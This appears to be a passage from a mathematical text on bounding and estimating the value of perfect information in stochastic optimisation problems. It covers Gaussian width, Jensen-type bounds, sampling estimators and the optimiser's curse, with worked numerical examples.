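In both examples, every decision has the same objective value at the mean costs. The gap then depends on how far the informed planner can exploit deviations from the mean, which depends on the shape of the feasible set X.

Let the costs be independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every fixed decision has an average cost of zero, so v(μ) = 0 and the gap is −E[min c·x]. Since −c has the same distribution as c, this is the same as

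w(X) = E[ max { c·x : x in X } ],

which geometers call the Gaussian width of X. Some definitions are twice as large because they measure X from one side to the other. Moving the whole set by a fixed vector a does not change its width, because c·a averages zero.

Three sets in d dimensions have very different widths.

The ball of radius 1 contains every x of length at most 1. The informed planner chooses the point on its surface directly opposite c, which lowers the objective by the length of c. This length averages slightly less than √d. For d = 100, the average is 9.98.

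The box in which every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 represents d separate yes-or-no choices. A planner who knows the costs accepts exactly the activities whose costs are negative. If each cost is standard normal, a planner who doesn't know it is indifferent to the activity, and knowing it gains 0.399 on average. The width is therefore 0.399d, or 39.9 for d = 100.

The simplex contains the decisions whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1, such as the shares of a budget given to d options. The planner puts everything into the cheapest option, so the width is the expected maximum of d standard normal variables. This is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

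To see why the last figure grows so slowly, let M be the largest of the d variables and t any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, exp(tE[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)]. This in turn is at most the sum of the d averages E[exp(tcᵢ)], each of which is exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln d)/t + t/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln d) makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

E[M] ≤ √(2 ln d).

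For 100 options this limit is 3.03, so adding options to a single choice increases the gap very little. The gap does grow in proportion to the number of choices, as in the box.

The Gaussian width also limits the gap when the decisions do not tie. Write the costs as c = μ + z, where z is the deviation from the mean. Then

gap = E[ max { −z·x − (μ·x − v(μ)) : x in X } ] ≤ E[ max { −z·x : x in X } ].

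The inequality holds because μ·x − v(μ), the extra average cost of x over the best decision, is never negative. So for a given pattern of deviations, the gap is largest when every decision has the same average cost. This extends the earlier result that information about a yes-or-no choice is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent. For independent normal costs with a common standard deviation σ, the right-hand side of the inequality is σw(X).

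### The radius bound

The Gaussian width requires a distribution. Aldridge gives a bound that needs only the variances of the costs and the largest length D of any feasible decision. The product −z·x is never more than the length of z times the length of x, so

gap ≤ E[ max { −z·x : x in X } ] ≤ D·E|z| ≤ D√(tr Σ).

Here tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the costs. The last step holds because an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The bound requires no optimisation and holds for any dependence between the costs.

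D is often easy to find. If every decision uses exactly k items once each, every decision vector has length √k, so D = √k. Aldridge lists values of √m for assigning m people to m tasks or touring m cities, √(m − 1) for spanning trees on m points, and √(2(m − 1)) for the shortest path across an m-by-m grid.

For independent standard normal costs with d = 100, tr Σ is 100 and the bound is 10D.

| Feasible set | Gap | D | Radius bound |
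|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | 9.98 | 1 | 10 |
| Box, entries from 0 to 1 | 39.9 | 10 | 100 |
| Simplex | 2.51 | 1 | 10 |

The bound is almost exact for the ball because the planner can always move directly against the deviations. For the box, measuring lengths from the centre instead of from zero reduces D to 5, which halves the bound to 50 without changing the gap.

On the simplex with normal costs, the bound is four times the gap, and shifting barely lowers it. The length of z includes the deviations of all 100 costs, but the planner benefits from only one of them. No bound that uses only the variances could be much lower. If one option, chosen at random, costs 9.95 less than average and each of the other 99 costs about 0.10 more, every cost still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the gap is 9.95. Normal costs give a gap of only 2.51 because a normal variable is almost never ten standard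 deviations from its mean.

If the costs are known to be normal and independent, a sharper bound is available for a finite set of N decisions. With a common standard deviation σ, the argument for the simplex gives

gap ≤ σD√(2 ln N).

For assigning 100 people, N is 100 factorial and D is 10, so this bound is 270σ, whereas the radius bound is 1,000σ.

The radius bound is far above the true gap in the two problems with costs near zero. It is 1,000 for 100 people with exponential costs, and about 202 for a spanning tree on 100 points with uniform costs. Costs in both problems are nonnegative, so WS is also nonnegative and the gap is at most v(μ). This limit is 100 in the first problem and 49.5 in the second, close to the true gaps of 98.4 and 48.3.

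### Known means and standard deviations, unknown dependence

The radius bound ignores the mean costs, so it is the same whether the decisions nearly tie or one is far cheaper than the rest. Natarajan, Teo and co-authors have a bound that uses the means for 0–1 problems, in which the planner either uses an activity or does not. The planner knows the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each cost, but not how the costs move together. Then

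WS ≥ min { Σ [μᵢxᵢ − σᵢ√(xᵢ(1 − xᵢ))] : x in conv X },

where conv X is the set of all weighted averages of feasible decisions. Subtracting the right-hand side from v(μ) gives an upper bound on the gap.

To derive the formula, let pᵢ be the probability that the informed planner uses activity i. The activity's average contribution to the total cost is μᵢpᵢ plus the covariance between its cost and the 0–1 variable that records its use. That variable has standard deviation √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), and a covariance is at least minus the product of the two standard deviations, so the contribution is at least μᵢpᵢ − σᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). The vector p lies in conv X because it is an average of feasible decisions, so the sum of these contributions is at least the minimum in the formula.

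The bound is exact in the sense that some joint distribution always attains it. Let p be the point of conv X where the minimum occurs, and draw feasible decisions at random so that their average is p. Whenever the drawn decision uses activity i, set its cost to

μᵢ − σᵢ√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

and otherwise set it to μᵢ + σᵢ√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). These costs have the required means and standard deviations. (If pᵢ is 0 or 1, any cost with the right mean and standard deviation will do, as long as it is independent of the draw.) A planner who follows the drawn decisions pays exactly the minimum in the formula on average, so WS cannot be higher than that. The example with one option 9.95 below average is this construction for the simplex.

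Now take a single project with mean cost μ and standard deviation σ, which the planner accepts or rejects. The formula becomes the minimum of μx − σ√(x(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1. Substituting x = (1 + u)/2 turns this into

½μ + ½(μu − σ√(1 − u²)), for u between −1 and 1.

The smallest value of the bracket is −√(μ² + σ²), so WS is at least (μ − √(μ² + σ²))/2. Since v(μ) is the smaller of μ and 0, or (μ − |μ|)/2,

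gap ≤ (√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|)/2 ≤ σ/2.

Perfect information about a choice between two options is therefore never worth more than half the standard deviation σ of the difference in their costs, whatever the distribution. When the expected costs are equal, a normally distributed difference comes fairly close to this limit, with a gap of 0.399σ. When the mean difference is two standard deviations from zero, the limit is 0.118σ, about 14 times the gap for a normal distribution, because some distributions make large deviations from the mean much more likely.

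For the haulier, the difference in cost between the routes has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, so the limit on the gap is (√26 − 1)/2 ≈ 2.05. The actual gap is 2, just below this limit. The gap would reach the limit if route B were 5.10 cheaper than A on about 40% of days and 5.10 more expensive on the rest. For Bickel's oil well, perfect information is worth at most $6.18 million to a risk-neutral company under any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, compared with $3.96 million under the normal distribution.

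The bound can be positive when the actual gap is zero. If route B costs 10 or 12 with equal probability, it is never cheaper than A, but the bound is 0.21 because other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation do have a gap.

The bound also doesn't account for limits on the values the costs can take. For 100 people with exponential costs, it gives a gap of at most 995, hardly better than the radius bound. The distribution that attains it sets the cost of every chosen pairing to −8.95, but exponential costs can't be negative.

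### Spreading the costs

A larger standard deviation does not guarantee a larger gap, so a general result needs a stricter notion of greater uncertainty, the mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz introduced the term in *Increasing Risk* (1970) for a change that moves probability from the centre of a distribution to its tails without moving the mean. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use here, in which the new costs are c + ε and the noise ε averages zero for every value of c.

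Such a spread never lowers the gap. Fix the original costs c and average over the noise alone. Because v is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

E[v(c + ε) | c] ≤ v(E[c + ε | c]) = v(c).

Averaging over c as well gives E[v(c + ε)] ≤ E[v(c)], so WS does not rise. The mean costs are unchanged, so v(μ) stays the same and the gap cannot fall.

Adding noise to a cost leaves the gap unchanged if the noise never changes the best decision. Suppose the haulier's route B costs 12 or 20 on congested days, with equal probability, instead of 16. The informed haulier still takes A on those days, and the gap is still 2. But if B costs 0 or 12 on clear days instead of 6, again with equal probability, the informed haulier takes A when B costs 12 and so pays 0 or 10, which averages 5 instead of 6. WS falls from 8 to 7.5, and the gap rises to 2.5.

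A financial option to buy a share at a fixed price is worth using only when the share price is higher, just as a forecast is worth having only when it changes the route. Rasmusen (2004), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, notes that a mean-preserving spread never lowers an option's value, and looks for stricter definitions of "riskier" under which the value always rises.

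When every deviation from the mean grows by the same factor s, the gap grows by at least that factor. The original cost vector is a mixture of the stretched one, with weight 1/s, and the mean, with weight 1 − 1/s. Since v is concave,

v(c) ≥ (1/s)·v(μ + s(c − μ)) + (1 − 1/s)·v(μ),

and taking averages shows that the original gap is at most 1/s times the new one. If route B costs 1 or 21 instead of 6 or 16, its deviations double and the gap rises from 2 to 4.5. When all the decisions tie at the mean, doubling the deviations exactly doubles the gap.

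Itami (1974) examined a related question in *Expected Objective Value of a Stochastic Linear Program*, measuring uncertainty by a covariance matrix. Under certain conditions, the expected optimal value of a maximisation problem does not fall as the objective coefficients become more uncertain, and does not rise as the right-hand sides of the constraints become more uncertain. Equivalently, when the objective is to minimise cost, WS does not rise as the costs become more uncertain, and does not fall as quantities such as demand become more uncertain.

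A covariance matrix alone does not determine the gap, so some conditions are necessary. For normal costs with a fixed mean, comparing covariance matrices is enough. If the new matrix equals the old one plus another covariance matrix, the new costs have the same distribution as the old ones plus independent, zero-mean normal noise. This is a mean-preserving spread, so the gap cannot fall.

### When more uncertainty lowers the value of information

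These results require the cost to be linear in the uncertain quantity. Without this condition, greater uncertainty can make information less valuable, as *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information* (Gould, 1974) showed.

One example is the firm whose plant supplies exactly 1 unit. Each unit of mismatch with demand costs 2, and a contract that absorbs the mismatch costs 1 in advance. Let demand be 1 with probability 1 − q, and otherwise 0 or 2 with equal probability. Raising q is a mean-preserving spread of demand. The firm pays 2q on average without the contract and 1 with it, so RP is the smaller of 2q and 1. If the firm knew demand in advance, it would sign the contract only when there would be a mismatch, so WS is q.

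| q | WS | RP | Jensen gap | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| ¾ | ¾ | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Jensen gap rises with q throughout, as Itami's result for right-hand sides suggests, but the EVPI rises only until q reaches ½ and then falls to zero. At q = ½ the firm is indifferent about signing. Above that, a mismatch is likely enough that the firm signs without a forecast, so a forecast would only save it the fee when there is no mismatch.

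*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* argues that this pattern is typical. As a parameter of the problem changes, the value of information should generally rise to a single peak and then fall, because the preference for one option over the others first weakens and then strengthens. *The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981) similarly found that features of the decision setting have no consistent effect on the value of information.

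The firm's example is consistent with the theorem on spreads, because the spread preserves mean demand but not mean cost. Without the contract, the firm pays twice the distance between demand and 1, so its average cost rises from 0 to 2 as q goes from 0 to 1. A spread that kept the average cost of each option fixed could not lower the EVPI.

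## Estimating the gap with bounds and samples

Finding v(μ) takes one optimisation, but finding WS exactly takes one per scenario. If 20 uncertain costs can each take 10 values independently, there are 10²⁰ scenarios. Some bounds need no optimisation, but they can be several times too high. A planner who can run a few hundred optimisations can solve the problem at chosen cost vectors to get guaranteed bounds, or at randomly drawn ones to get a statistical estimate.

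### Dividing the costs into cells

Suppose the planner divides the possible costs into cells. Cell k has probability p_k, and the average cost vector within it is m_k. Since v is concave, Jensen's inequality applies inside each cell, so the average of v over cell k is at most v(m_k). WS is therefore at most Σ p_k v(m_k), and

gap ≥ v(μ) − Σ p_k v(m_k).

This takes one optimisation per cell.

An upper bound on the gap requires a lower bound on WS. If there is a single cost and the cell is an interval from a to b with mean m, the graph of v never falls below the straight line joining its two ends. The average height of that line over the cell is its height at m, so within the cell

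E[v(c)] ≥ ((b − m)/(b − a))·v(a) + ((m − a)/(b − a))·v(b).

This is the Edmundson–Madansky inequality. Its right-hand side is the average of v when all the probability in the cell is moved to the two ends, in the proportions that keep the mean at m. Birge and Wets (1983), in *Designing Approximation Schemes for Stochastic Optimization Problems*, credit Madansky with introducing both kinds of bound to stochastic programming.

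The bounds can be checked against the example of the contractor whose job has a cost uniformly distributed between −2 and 1, where the exact gap is 1/6. With one cell, m is the overall mean, −½, and the lower bound is zero. Moving the probability to the ends puts one half on −2, where v is −2, and one half on 1, where v is 0. WS is then at least −1, and the gap is at most ½. These are the tightest bounds that the range and the mean alone can give, because a cost of −2 or 1 with equal probability has a gap of exactly ½, and a constant cost of −½ has a gap of zero.

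Splitting the interval at the mean gives two cells of probability ½, with means −1.25 and 0.25. The values of v at these means are −1.25 and 0, which average −0.625, so the gap is at least 0.125. For the upper bound, v averages −1.25 over the ends of the left cell and −0.25 over the ends of the right cell. These average −0.75, so the gap is at most 0.25.

| Cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
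| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two, split at the mean | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Four of equal width | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Two, split at zero | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Each halving of the cells divides the difference between the bounds by four. Only the cell containing the bend at zero contributes to this difference, and halving that cell halves both its probability and the error inside it. Splitting at the bend makes v linear in each cell, so two cells give the exact answer.

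It therefore matters where the planner splits. Birge and Wets suggest splitting one cell at a time. When demand is random, they compare the slopes of the cost function at the two ends of each edge of the cell and split the edge where the slopes differ most. When costs are random and some decisions come later, they note that the slopes change with the first-stage decision and suggest splitting the most probable cell.

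With a single decision, the planner can be more selective about which cells to split, because the slopes of v are the optimal decisions. If one decision is optimal at every corner of a cell, it is optimal throughout the cell, so v is linear there and further splitting gains nothing. The contractor's two cells are equally probable, but accepting the job is optimal at both ends of the left one, so only the right one needs another split.

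### Why the corners multiply

The lower bound on the gap works the same way for any number of costs and any dependence between them. The upper bound is harder to extend. If each of d costs has its own range, the cell is a box with 2^d corners, and the planner must solve the problem at every corner. Twenty costs give 1,048,576 corners, and dividing the box into smaller cells adds more.

Let λᵢ be the fraction of the way that cost i has moved from the bottom of its range to the top. Applying the straight-line argument to one cost at a time shows that v(c) is at least a weighted average of its values at the corners. Each corner's weight is the product of λᵢ for every cost at the top of its range and 1 − λᵢ for every cost at the bottom. Averaging this bound over the distribution of costs requires the average of each product. If the costs are independent, this is the product of the averages, so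 the planner needs only the mean of each cost.

Suppose two roads have independent costs, each uniform between 6 and 16. The four corners of the square of possible costs each have weight ¼, and the cheaper road costs 6 at three of them and 16 at the fourth. WS is therefore at least 8.5, and the gap is at most 11 − 8.5 = 2.5. The true gap is 1.67.

These weights can give a false bound when the road costs are not independent. In the earlier example where exactly one road costs 6 each day and the other costs 16, the ranges and the means are the same, but the gap is 5. The correct weight for the corner where both roads cost 16 is the average of λ₁λ₂, which is zero because the roads are never congested on the same day. The corrected weights give a bound of 5.

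For more than two costs, the planner needs the average product of every subset of them. Narum, Maggioni and Wallace (2023), in *On the safe side of stochastic programming*, attribute this extension to Frauendorfer and warn that estimating so many averages accurately is often unrealistic.

They also describe an approach that needs fewer optimisations. It encloses the costs in a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in more dimensions. With d costs, a simplex has only d + 1 corners, so 20 costs need 21 optimisations instead of about a million. The mean costs alone determine the weights of the corners, whatever the dependence between the costs. For the two roads, a triangle with corners (6, 6), (26, 6) and (6, 26) contains every possible pair of costs. The lower cost is 6 at all three corners, so WS is at least 6 and the gap is at most 5. This is twice the bound for independent roads, but it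 cannot be reduced when the dependence is unknown, because the gap is 5 if exactly one road is clear each day.

Birge and Wallace (1987), in *A Separable Piecewise Linear Upper Bound for Stochastic Linear Programs*, give another way to avoid the corners when supplies, demands and capacities are random. They bound the optimal cost from above by a sum of terms that are easy to average. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of random quantities, and the bound is exact if the optimal cost is linear in them.

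### Which bound settles a purchase

Avriel and Williams derived bounds on the EVPI in *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*. For linear and convex programmes, they showed how to obtain these bounds from post-optimal analysis, the calculations done after solving the original problem.

Huang, Vertinsky and Ziemba (1977), in *Sharp Bounds on the Value of Perfect Information*, obtained tighter bounds for simple recourse problems, where the later decision only makes up shortages or disposes of surpluses at given costs. An example is when the outlet supplied by Madansky's factory buys missing items locally. Their methods also cover nonlinear returns and risk-averse planners, and they tried them on a portfolio problem. When the random variables are independent, the calculation mostly involves one-dimensional integrals and several similar nonlinear programmes, and the planner can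 make the bounds as tight as desired by doing more computation. For dependent variables, they had to replace the Edmundson–Madansky bound with a weaker one.

In such problems RP is no longer v(μ), so the planner has to know or bound RP as well as WS. If demand is random, the optimal cost is also convex, which reverses the two inequalities. The factory with 100 items in stock and a shortfall price of $2 meets the average demand of 95 at a cost of $95, so WS is at least $95. It pays $70 and $140 at the extreme demands of 70 and 120, so WS is at most their average, $105. Since RP is $107.50, the EVPI is between $2.50 and $12.50. Splitting the demand range at 100, where the slope of the cost changes, gives exact values of $99 for WS and $8.50 for the EVPI.

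Morris and Thompson (1980), in *A note on the "value" of bounds on EVPI in stochastic programming*, objected to the literature's focus on tight upper bounds, which they regarded as "a problem without an application". They considered lower bounds important, but found that the few available ones required an extremely large amount of computation.

A buyer can sometimes use just one of the bounds to decide whether perfect information is worth its price. If the contractor can learn the job's cost for 0.10, the two-cell lower bound of 0.125 justifies the purchase. If the price is 0.30, the contractor should decline, because the upper bound is 0.25. A price of 0.15 lies between the two bounds, but using four cells raises the lower bound to 0.156, so the contractor should buy.

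Most surveys and forecasts are imperfect, which makes upper bounds more useful than Morris and Thompson allowed. No forecast is worth more than perfect information, so the upper bound of 0.25 rules out paying 0.30 for any forecast. *The Maximum Possible EVPI* applies this reasoning when the probabilities are unknown, by finding the largest EVPI that any probabilities could produce. A lower bound on the EVPI cannot justify buying an imperfect forecast, but a cell bound can if the forecast reveals which cell the costs are in.

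A planner choosing between sources of information needs both bounds, because one source is certainly worth more than another if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. *A Data Collection Strategy for Estimation of Cost Coefficients* computes bounds in sequence to find the most valuable source for refining the cost estimates in a linear programme.

The complaint about the amount of computation is fair for random demand, where a lower bound on the EVPI requires an upper bound on WS, which is computed from the corners. For a single decision with random costs, the lower bound on the EVPI takes less computation than the upper bound, since it needs only the cell means.

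### Jensen's bound in current software

Solvers for stochastic programmes still use the simplest of these bounds, which has one cell. mpi-sppy's *Jensen's Bound as potential starting bound* describes an option in that Python package to solve a single average scenario before the main algorithm begins. The optimal cost of this scenario, EV, becomes the first lower bound on RP. The package also evaluates the scenario's optimal first-stage decision across all the real scenarios. If the decision is feasible in all of them, this gives EEV, an upper bound on RP.

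When only demand is random, EV is never above WS, and some of the package's algorithms compute WS anyway in their first pass through the scenarios. The advantage of EV is that it is available sooner. When yields are random, EV can also be the tighter bound. For the farmer with two crops, one for wet years and one for dry years, EV and RP are both −1, while WS is −2.

The lower bound is valid only if the cost of the later decisions is convex in the random data, and the package leaves part of this check to the user. Random prices for the later decisions usually make that cost concave. For the buyer with a fallback supplier, the average scenario costs 10, but RP is 8, so 10 is not a lower bound. Averaging can also produce an impossible scenario. In one of the package's examples, each client is either present or absent, so the average scenario contains fractions of clients that whole-number assignments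 cannot serve.

### Estimating the gap from a sample

Sampling avoids the corners altogether. Let c₁, …, c_n now be independent draws of the whole cost vector, with average c̄. The plug-in estimator replaces both averages in the definition of the gap with sample averages:

estimate = v(c̄) − (1/n) Σ v(cᵢ).

The sample estimate of the gap takes n + 1 optimisations to compute. It equals the average regret over the sample of x(c̄), the decision that is optimal for the average sampled costs, so it is never negative.

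The estimate is too low on average. Its second term has mean WS, so it adds no bias. But c̄ is random with mean μ, so Jensen's inequality gives E[v(c̄)] ≤ v(μ). The expected estimate is therefore below the gap by v(μ) − E[v(c̄)], which is the Jensen gap of the averaged costs. Aldridge shows that this shortfall is at most D√(tr Σ/n), the radius bound with the variances divided by n.

Sample average approximation minimises a sample average in place of the true expected cost. *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proves that the approximation's expected optimal value never exceeds the true optimum and never falls as the sample grows. With linear costs, that expected value is E[v(c̄)], which equals WS when n = 1 and rises towards v(μ) as n increases.

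Concavity also shows that E[v(c̄)] cannot fall when the sample grows by one. Leaving out each of n + 1 draws in turn gives n + 1 averages of n draws, and the mean of those averages is the average of all n + 1 draws. Since v is concave, its value at the overall average is at least the mean of its values at the n-draw averages. Taking expectations gives the result.

The table shows this rise for the contractor's job and for a version with costs between −1.5 and 1.5, where accepting and rejecting are equally good on average.

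| n | Mean cost −½: average v(c̄) | Average estimate | Mean cost 0: average v(c̄) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.667 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.574 | 0.093 | −0.250 | 0.125 |
| 5 | −0.517 | 0.149 | −0.156 | 0.219 |
| 10 | −0.503 | 0.163 | −0.110 | 0.265 |
| 100 | −0.500 | 0.167 | −0.035 | 0.340 |
| True value | −0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.375 |

With 10 draws, the estimate is about 2% too low in the first case and 29% too low in the second. Aldridge's limit on the shortfall is 0.274 in both cases because it does not depend on how close the decisions are. When the mean is well away from a boundary, c̄ rarely crosses it and the bias quickly becomes negligible as n grows, but at a tie the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

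A planner who already knows μ can estimate the gap without bias by averaging the regret, cᵢ·x(μ) − v(cᵢ), over the draws. Subtracting the average of v(cᵢ) from v(μ) is also unbiased but usually less precise. For the contractor, the standard deviation of v(c) is 0.667 and that of the regret is 0.289, so averaging regrets needs about a fifth as many draws for the same precision. The regret varies less because it compares the two decisions on the same costs, which removes much of the variation they share.

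### Confidence intervals

When x(μ) is the only optimal decision at μ, Aldridge proves that the plug-in estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the regrets cᵢ·x(c̄) − v(cᵢ). A 95% confidence interval is therefore

estimate ± 1.96·s/√n.

For the contractor, 100 draws give a margin of about 0.057, a third of the gap. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,200 draws.

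Aldridge also gives a guarantee that does not rely on a normal approximation. If no two possible cost vectors are more than δ apart, the probability that the estimate differs from its own mean by u or more is at most 2·exp(−nu²/(2D²δ²)). For the contractor, δ is 3 and D is 1, so guaranteeing a margin of 0.01 with 95% probability requires about 660,000 draws. This margin does not include the bias.

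The normal approximation works because v is nearly linear around μ, so v(c̄) − v(μ) is close to (c̄ − μ)·x(μ), an average of independent terms. If several decisions are optimal at μ, v has a bend there. The difference then behaves like the minimum of several normal variables, one for each optimal decision, and is no longer normal.

A larger sample does not fix this, because the bias and the width of the interval both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In the contractor's tied case, the usual interval still contains the true gap about 95% of the time in large samples, but when it misses, the whole interval is almost always too low. If a planner uses estimate + 1.645·s/√n as a 95% upper limit, the true gap will exceed it about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

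The 95% interval becomes less reliable as more decisions tie. In the earlier example with 100 tied options and independent standard normal costs, the gap is 2.51 and the bias is 2.51/√n, while the interval's margin is about 2.1/√n. The interval therefore contains the true gap only about a quarter of the time, however large the sample.

Dupacova (1995), in *Bounds for Stochastic Programs in Particular for Recourse Problems*, builds a confidence interval for WS from the optimal costs of the separate scenarios, v(c₁), …, v(c_n). These costs are independent, so the central limit theorem applies to their average when their variance is finite, even if some decisions tie. This avoids relying on the distribution of the optimal sample value, which is asymptotically normal only under stringent assumptions. If μ is known, subtracting the interval from v(μ) gives a confidence interval for the gap.

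### The optimiser's curse

The bias in v(c̄) also affects a planner who has no interest in the value of information, but who estimates the costs, chooses the decision with the lowest estimated cost, and expects a cost of v(c̄). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the result of such a choice will be worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate is favourable. If three projects are all worth nothing and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

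The true expected cost of the chosen decision is μ·x(c̄), so the expected disappointment is

E[μ·x(c̄) − v(c̄)] = (v(μ) − E[v(c̄)]) + (E[μ·x(c̄)] − v(μ)).

The first bracket is the bias of the plug-in estimator, and the second is the expected loss from choosing the wrong decision. With 10 draws, the contractor wrongly rejects the job 3.4% of the time and loses ½ each time, so the disappointment is 0.003 + 0.017 = 0.020. When all decisions are equally good at μ, no choice is wrong, so the disappointment equals the bias.

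The disappointment can be very large when there are many alternatives. In the earlier assignment problem with 100 people and exponential costs, the best assignment for a given day costs 1.63 on average that day. If the planner keeps that assignment and the costs change independently every day, it will cost 100 a day on average.

Smith and Winkler found that the disappointment is smaller when the true values of the alternatives are further apart. They later discovered an error in their simulations, and their 2007 *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* replaced the numbers, but the pattern remained.

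In their Bayesian remedy, the planner combines each estimate with prior knowledge of what such costs are usually like, then chooses using the resulting posterior means. A posterior mean is the average true cost given the data, so if the prior is right, choosing the lowest one causes no disappointment on average. A planner who knows that every pairing has a mean cost of 1 would ignore the one day's differences and predict 100.

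Another remedy is to choose a decision x̂ from one sample and average its regret, c·x̂ − v(c), over a fresh sample. Because μ·x̂ is at least v(μ), the expected value of this estimate is at least the true gap. With 10 draws for choosing the decision, the contractor's fresh-sample estimate averages 0.184 and the plug-in estimate 0.163, compared with a true gap of 0.167. For the 100 tied options, the fresh-sample estimate is unbiased because every option has the same expected cost. The new regrets are also independent once x̂ is fixed, so the usual upper confidence limit is valid in large samples despite the ties.

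Mak and colleagues use a related method to estimate the loss from using a proposed decision instead of the optimal one. They draw a batch of scenarios, subtract the lowest possible average cost for that batch from the average cost of the proposed decision, and repeat this for many independent batches. The difference is never negative, and on average it is at least the true loss, because the lowest cost in a batch underestimates the true optimal cost on average. The mean difference over many batches is approximately normal, even if several decisions are optimal, so it can be used to calculate an upper confidence limit on the loss. Their test problems include a telecommunications network with 10⁷⁰ scenarios.

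Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, report that such a test usually takes about 30 optimisations, and they develop an alternative that needs less computation. A planner can therefore check a decision without finding the true optimum, although small batches may make a good decision look worse than it is.

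## The covariance between costs and decisions

Sampling estimates the size of the gap but does not explain its cause. Aldridge proposed in November 2026 that the gap comes from a negative covariance between costs and decisions. The covariance is negative because a planner who sees the costs uses each activity more when it is cheap.

### Decisions that move against the costs

Let x(c) be a decision that is optimal at the costs c, and take any two cost vectors c and c′. Each decision is the cheapest at its own costs, so

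c·x(c) ≤ c·x(c′) and c′·x(c′) ≤ c′·x(c).

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (c′ − c)·(x(c′) − x(c)) ≤ 0. When costs change, the optimal decision therefore shifts, on balance, away from activities that have become more expensive.

To measure this for a whole decision, Aldridge takes the covariance between each activity's cost and its use, and adds these up over the activities:

Cov(c, x(c)) = E[(c − μ)·x(c)].

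For the haulier, only route B's cost varies. It is 5 below its mean on clear days, when the informed haulier uses B, and 5 above it on congested days, when the haulier doesn't. The covariance is ½·(−5)·1 + ½·5·0 = −2.5. Under the earlier scheme of charges, (μ − c)·x, an informed haulier would pay an average tax of 2.5, equal to the size of the covariance, all of it for using B on clear days.

The gap is only 2, and the negative covariance is never smaller than the gap. The decision x(c) is feasible at the mean costs but may not be optimal there, so

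v(μ) ≤ μ·x(c) = v(c) + (μ − c)·x(c).

Averaging over c gives

gap ≤ −Cov(c, x(c)).

The two sides differ by E[μ·x(c)] − v(μ). This is how much more the informed planner's decisions would cost on average than x(μ) if every cost equalled its mean. The informed haulier uses B half of the time, and B costs 1 more than A on average, so the difference is ½.

This bound is older than Aldridge's work. Dragomir and Ionescu (1994) proved it for differentiable convex functions of one variable in *Some converse of Jensen's Inequality and Applications*. Dragomir (1999) gives the version for several variables in *A Converse of the Jensen Inequality for Convex Mappings of Several Variables* and credits it to earlier work with Goh. Both proofs average the inequality used above, with the slope of the function in place of the decision. In a linear programme, v has bends where it is not differentiable, but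 the argument above still holds there because it requires only an optimal decision at each cost vector.

Dragomir also derives a cruder bound that uses only ranges. If the costs lie in a box with diagonal L and the decisions in a box with diagonal W, the gap is at most LW/4. For a single project that the planner accepts or rejects, this bound is a quarter of the range of its cost. The contractor's costs have a range of 3, so the bound is 0.75. The gap would equal this bound if the job cost −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability.

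The covariance bound is never larger than the radius bound, since (μ − c)·x(c) is at most the length of c − μ times the length of x(c), although Aldridge writes that neither bound dominates the other. The radius bound takes less work. For 100 people with exponential assignment costs, the radius bound is 1,000 and the covariance bound is 98.4, which equals the gap because every assignment costs the same at the mean costs.

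### Adding the uncertainty gradually

To turn the bound into an equality, Aldridge scales the uncertainty up from nothing to its actual level. Let

c_s = μ + s(c − μ), for s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 every scenario has the mean costs, at s = ½ each deviation from the mean is half its actual size, and at s = 1 every scenario has its actual costs.

Fix one scenario, and let g(s) = (c − μ)·x(c_s). Take two levels s < t. The decision x(c_s) is feasible at the costs c_t, and x(c_t) is feasible at c_s, so

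v(c_t) ≤ v(c_s) + (t − s)g(s) and v(c_s) ≤ v(c_t) − (t − s)g(t).

These inequalities express the fact that an optimal decision is a supergradient of v. This means that the straight-line function with slope x(c) that touches the graph of v at c is nowhere below the graph. Together they give

(t − s)g(t) ≤ v(c_t) − v(c_s) ≤ (t − s)g(s),

so g never rises as s increases. Now divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal steps and add up the changes in v. The total, v(c) − v(μ), lies between the average of g at the right-hand ends of the steps and its average at the left-hand ends. These averages differ by (g(0) − g(1))/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Hence

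v(c) − v(μ) = ∫ g(s) ds, for s from 0 to 1.

Averaging over the scenarios and changing the sign gives the identity:

gap = −∫ E[(c − μ)·x(c_s)] ds = −∫ Cov(c_s, x(c_s))/s ds.

The covariance is s times the expectation in the middle expression because c_s deviates from its mean by s(c − μ), hence the division by s. The averaging step is valid if X is bounded and the costs have finite means. It is also valid for an unbounded X if the costs have finite variances and the decisions grow at most in proportion to the costs.

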